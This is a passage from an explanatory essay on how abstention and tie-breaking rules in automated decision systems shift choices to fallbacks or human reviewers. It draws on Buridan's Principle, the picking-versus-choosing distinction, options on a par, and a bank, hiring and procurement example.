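But the line may do less harm in its new place. If a lender's model must approve or refuse every application, a score difference of 0.001 at the cutoff can decide whether an applicant gets a loan. Suppose the model instead approves only the clearest applications and sends those just below the line to a reviewer, who approves 90% of them. Then only one in ten of the applicants just below the line is refused, though all of them have to wait for the review.

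### Buridan's Principle

In a philosophical puzzle named after Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) generalizes the puzzle in *Buridan's Principle*, where he argues that no mechanism can guarantee a decision between separate options within a fixed time if its input varies continuously.

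The proof goes as follows:

1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there.
2. Choose any deadline. The ass's position at the deadline depends on its starting point.
3. Assume that this dependence is continuous, so that a small enough change in the starting point changes the final position only slightly.
4. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the final position also goes from 0 to 1. Because it cannot jump, it must pass through every value in between.
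5. From some range of starting points, the ass is therefore still between the bales at the deadline.

The proof doesn't depend on how the ass decides, so adding a special action for undecided cases doesn't help. In Lamport's example, a driver must either cross a railway line before a train arrives or wait for it to pass. The driver might resolve to stop whenever the decision is too close to call. According to Lamport, "this merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver must still decide in time whether it is too close to call. Random disturbances don't help either, because they can push a driver into hesitation as well as out of it.

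The principle does not apply to most steps in a digital pipeline because their inputs are discrete. When software compares a score with a threshold, both numbers are already stored as bits. Each bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the circuit doesn't read the voltage while it is changing. The comparison therefore finishes on time even if the two numbers are equal.

The principle applies where a computer takes input from the outside world, such as when a device sends a signal at an arbitrary moment or a camera turns light into numbers. A circuit that reads a signal while it is changing may produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some circuits then read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers call this the *arbiter problem*. They deal with it by giving the circuit more time to settle, because the chance that it has not settled falls exponentially. If that chance halved every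 nanosecond, 30 extra nanoseconds would reduce it about a billionfold.

Buridan's Principle concerns how long a decision takes, not whether there is a good reason for it. So it does not prove that a model with an "abstain" option will get stuck, or that its abstentions are arbitrary. The argument that applies to stored scores is the one about steps of 0.001, which does not depend on continuity.

### Waiting for evidence

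Lamport also describes a case in which stopping helps. A driver heads towards a tree in the middle of the road and must pass it on the left or the right. If the driver can stop first, both routes remain open and the car never hits the tree. The driver might hesitate for a long time, but that is unlikely and much safer than a crash. At the railway crossing, by contrast, stopping before the tracks is already one of the two options, because it means waiting for the train.

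The same difference appears in fraud checks. Suppose a bank's model finds a payment equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. The bank holds the payment and asks the customer, who confirms it ten minutes later. The confirmation removes the tie, so nobody has to break it. But if the payment was for concert tickets that the seller reserved for five minutes, the hold had the same effect as a refusal.

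Waiting removes a choice only if useful evidence arrives while the options are still available. If a bank holds 200 payments and customers reply about 180 of them in time, waiting has removed most of the choices. The bank still needs a rule for the other 20, so those choices have moved to that rule.

### Granting both options

Lamport suggests that someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream have half of each. The company with one interview slot could similarly add a second and interview both Amara and Bilal. This takes an hour of a manager's time, and neither applicant loses to the other because of list order.

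The solution has limits. If there is only one job, the company must still choose after the interviews, although it will know more by then. If another applicant scored 0.899, the company must also explain why two interview slots were enough. Some options also don't combine well. For example, a driver who steers halfway between left and right hits the tree.

### Asking someone with authority

A person can also decide for reasons that the model lacked. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by the philosopher Ruth Chang that applies this idea to recruitment. When two candidates present what Chang calls a hard choice, the software refers them to the hiring committee. The committee clarifies which values matter for the job, and its answer changes how the software handles later cases. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it illustrates a design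 but does not show that the design works in real companies.

Suppose Amara has the better sales record and Bilal speaks more languages. The committee decides that the company should expand abroad, so it chooses Bilal. The model could not have found this reason in the applications, because the company had not yet set that goal. The committee had the authority to set it, which the model would have lacked even with much better data.

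In this example, abstention moves the choice to the committee, and the choice is no longer arbitrary. It would still be arbitrary if the committee had 30 seconds per case and took the first name on the screen. The reasons people give are also not always their own. In Anthropic's trial, analysts often justified their choices with arguments from an agent whose preference came from a coin flip.

Some systems can't wait for a committee to decide. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that human oversight is insufficient in many settings. One of Wang's examples is a self-driving car, whose software selects a path at every time step.

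### Picking and choosing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing* (taking an option because one prefers it) from *picking* (taking an option without preferring it to the others). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, describes picking as common and often sensible, because it is easier than choosing.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. Abstaining isn't neutral here, because it leaves you with no sweet, which is the outcome you like less. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by equally balanced reasons, however much is at stake.

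This distinction helps to settle part of the dispute. If "the choice" means that some outcome follows, abstention can never remove it, but this is true by definition, so we learn little from it about any particular pipeline. Abstention can remove the choice in the sense of picking, because the customer's reply or the committee's goal turns picking into choosing. A fallback to list order only moves the picking from one part of the software to another.

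Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists deferring, picking, randomising and judging as ways to settle a matter when an agent's own reasons don't single out an option. When a model defers a case because it has no basis for choosing, the person who receives the case may still have one.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Amara and Bilal may have the same score without being interchangeable. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang defines a hard choice as one between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*. Typically, each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang rejects the common assumption that one of two values must always be better than, worse than or equal to the other.

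Philosophers use the *small improvement test* to tell such cases from ordinary ties. Suppose the committee can't say whether Amara or Bilal is better, and Amara then earns a first-aid certificate that makes her application slightly stronger. If the two had been equal, the certificate would put Amara ahead, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. If the committee still can't say who is better, the two applicants were not equal.

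A single numerical score can't represent this result. If Amara and Bilal both score 0.9 and the certificate adds 0.001 to hers, Amara wins. Wang argues that AI agents designed to optimise a goal therefore can't identify hard choices. Some methods avoid a single score and list every option that no other option beats in all respects, but these lists don't identify hard choices either. In Wang's example, a basket with three apples and four oranges and one with one apple and seven oranges would both be listed, whether a customer liked them equally, preferred one or couldn't compare them.

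Gerasimou (2021) points out that it is unclear how to separate indifference from indecision in records of what people chose if a person may have incomplete preferences. A model trained on these records can therefore give options tied scores even when the choice between them is hard.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons why a person may be unable to answer. One is *conflict* between strong priorities, as in a version of the trolley problem where the person must choose whether a runaway trolley hits their mother or 1,000 strangers. The other is *indifference*, as in a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A forced choice records a preference in both cases.

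In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Even a general "undecided" answer that didn't separate conflict from indifference helped, because it showed that the question was close to the point where the person's preference changes. An abstention can therefore help settle later cases, but only if the pipeline records it instead of overwriting it with a fallback's answer.

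Chang and Wang disagree about when to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. Chang accepts a coin flip if the options are uncertain or can't be compared, but argues that when two options are on a par, nothing about them justifies it, though an outside reason such as saving time might. Wang thinks it depends on what is at stake. Flipping a coin seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Chang and Wang may often agree in practice, because saving time is a good reason to flip a coin about a holiday but a poor one in the student's case.

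A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge, in which case waiting for evidence could in principle settle all of them. On Chang's view, the student could know exactly what would follow from each option and still find the choice just as hard. Someone would then have to commit to one of the values, as the hiring committee did. Wang argues that an AI agent could make such a commitment only if it could change its own objectives, and that the benefits and risks of allowing this are unclear.

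### When the status quo wins

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley drops the usual assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. He adds an assumption of *inertia*, meaning that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo.

In Bewley's theory, a person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They prefer a new plan only if its expected value is higher for every probability in the range. Suppose replacing its booking software would save a hospital €10,000 if many patients book online and cost it an extra €5,000 if few do. The managers can say only that the probability of many online bookings is between 30% and 60%.

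| Current software | Proposed change | Expected gain at 30% | Expected gain at 60% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Switch to new | −€500 | +€4,000 | Keep old |
| New | Switch to old | +€500 | −€4,000 | Keep new |

The hospital keeps whichever software it already has. The facts about the two products are the same in both rows, so the choice depends only on which one the hospital started with. If the lowest plausible probability were 40%, switching to the new software would gain at least €1,000, so the hospital would switch.

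The inertia rule has a practical advantage. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and the hospital can't compare either with B. If the hospital freely swaps options it can't compare, it could exchange A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. Under the inertia rule, it refuses both exchanges.

But the rule doesn't follow from incomplete preferences alone. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality. The rule also preserves a bad starting point as firmly as a good one, and some decisions have no obvious starting point. Nobody holds the open interview slot yet, so a company that treats the internal applicant as the status quo has already decided whom abstention will favour.

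### Changing only what follows an abstention

Developers can test how much an abstention leaves to the next step. They keep the model fixed, change only the fallback and compare the outcomes:

1. Save the model's outputs for a set of cases, including the abstentions. Running the model again could change some outputs through rounding or sampling.
2. Apply the current fallback and record the outcome of every case.
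3. Apply a different fallback to the same saved outputs.
4. Count the cases whose outcome changed, and check who gained and who lost.

Suppose the bank's model decides 800 of 1,000 payments and holds 200. If the bank doesn't ask customers about the held payments, it could use a fallback rule that approves them all or one that blocks them all, and switching between the two would change 200 outcomes. If it asks first and 180 customers reply in time, the same switch would change only 20, so asking removes nine tenths of the choices the bank would otherwise have made by fallback rule.

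The number of changed outcomes can never exceed the number of abstentions, but it can be misleadingly low. For example, Amara comes first both in order of arrival and in the alphabet, so replacing one rule with the other changes nothing, even though both favour her. The test therefore needs fallbacks that could plausibly disagree. If a fallback is random, the developer should first measure how often repeated draws give different results for the same pair, because two separate coin flips differ half the time.

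Saved outputs are not enough if people handle the declined cases, because people may decide differently when they have more information or time. A company can randomly assign new declined cases to one of two procedures, such as review by a committee or by a single recruiter, and compare the results. This estimates how often the procedure matters, but it can't show whether a particular applicant would have had a different outcome under the other procedure.

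A positive result shows that the model left some outcomes open and that the next step settled them, but not that it settled them badly. Replacing list order with a well-informed committee should change outcomes, and that may be the reason for replacing it.

The result also doesn't show who is responsible. Imagine two companies whose software breaks ties between applicants in favor of whoever applied first. At one, the managers discussed the rule and published it. At the other, nobody knew how the sorting function handled ties. The test gives the same result for both, but their managers differ in what they knew and what they can justify. Not knowing doesn't necessarily excuse the second company, which could have run the test.

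*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes decisions about how to decide, such as adopting a rule, flipping a coin or delegating. Delegation can save the delegator a lot of thought while "exporting" the burden to someone else. It can also deflect responsibility, sometimes for a good reason, as when governments give unpopular decisions about the money supply to independent central banks.

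An organisation that programs a model to abstain makes a decision of this kind. It may not be responsible for every later judgement by a competent reviewer, but it is responsible for choosing the reviewer, the time limit and the rule for when time runs out. Dividing responsibility for a particular mistake among the developer, the organisation and the reviewer is a legal and moral question that comparing outcomes cannot answer.

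### A thousand ties between two suppliers

One might object that none of this matters for true ties, because when two options are equally good, the tie-break rule can't make the result worse.

Suppose a city's purchasing software compares two suppliers, Ash and Birch, for 1,000 contracts. Their prices and quality are identical, so they tie every time. If list order settles the ties and Ash comes first, Ash gets all 1,000 contracts. If a separate fair draw settles each tie, each supplier gets about 500 contracts, with a more than 99% chance that the number is between 450 and 550. If each contract brings a profit of €2,000, list order gives Ash €2 million and Birch nothing, while the draws give each about €1 million.

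The objection is correct about the quality of each contract, because the city gets the same goods at the same price. But the suppliers care who wins, and the city may care too if Birch closes and leaves it with one supplier. The software can also hide the original cause. If it gives higher scores to suppliers with more completed contracts, Ash's first win puts it ahead in the second comparison, and an auditor would find one tie and 999 decisions that appear justified.

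Reviewing one contract at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because choosing Ash is reasonable in each case. Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* if what it requires in one case depends on what happens in others. Proportional treatment is an example. They show that asking about single cases can't reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities at all. The city has to ask about the whole series to find out whether people want contracts shared between equal suppliers.

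Instead of using a lottery, the software could alternate between the suppliers, which gives each exactly 500 contracts but requires a record of earlier ties. The city might also have a good reason to use one supplier throughout, such as compatible spare parts. In that case the two options are not really tied, and the software should include the reason in its comparison.

The objection holds when nobody has a stake in which option wins and the effects don't accumulate. It doesn't matter which of the identical sweets you take. If a program finds two identical copies of a file on the same disk, it can open whichever is listed first. List order may also be acceptable for a single small contract. The second supplier loses an even chance of winning, but that chance may be worth less than the effort of organising a draw.

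Repeatedly taking the first option is harmless if the order varies independently of who the options are. If 1,000 ties involve 1,000 different pairs of suppliers and the software shuffles each list, taking the first name is the same as a fair draw. But a fixed order can cause trouble even when the options have no interests of their own. If a program always downloads from the first of two identical servers, one user does no harm, but a million users could overload that server while the other sits idle.
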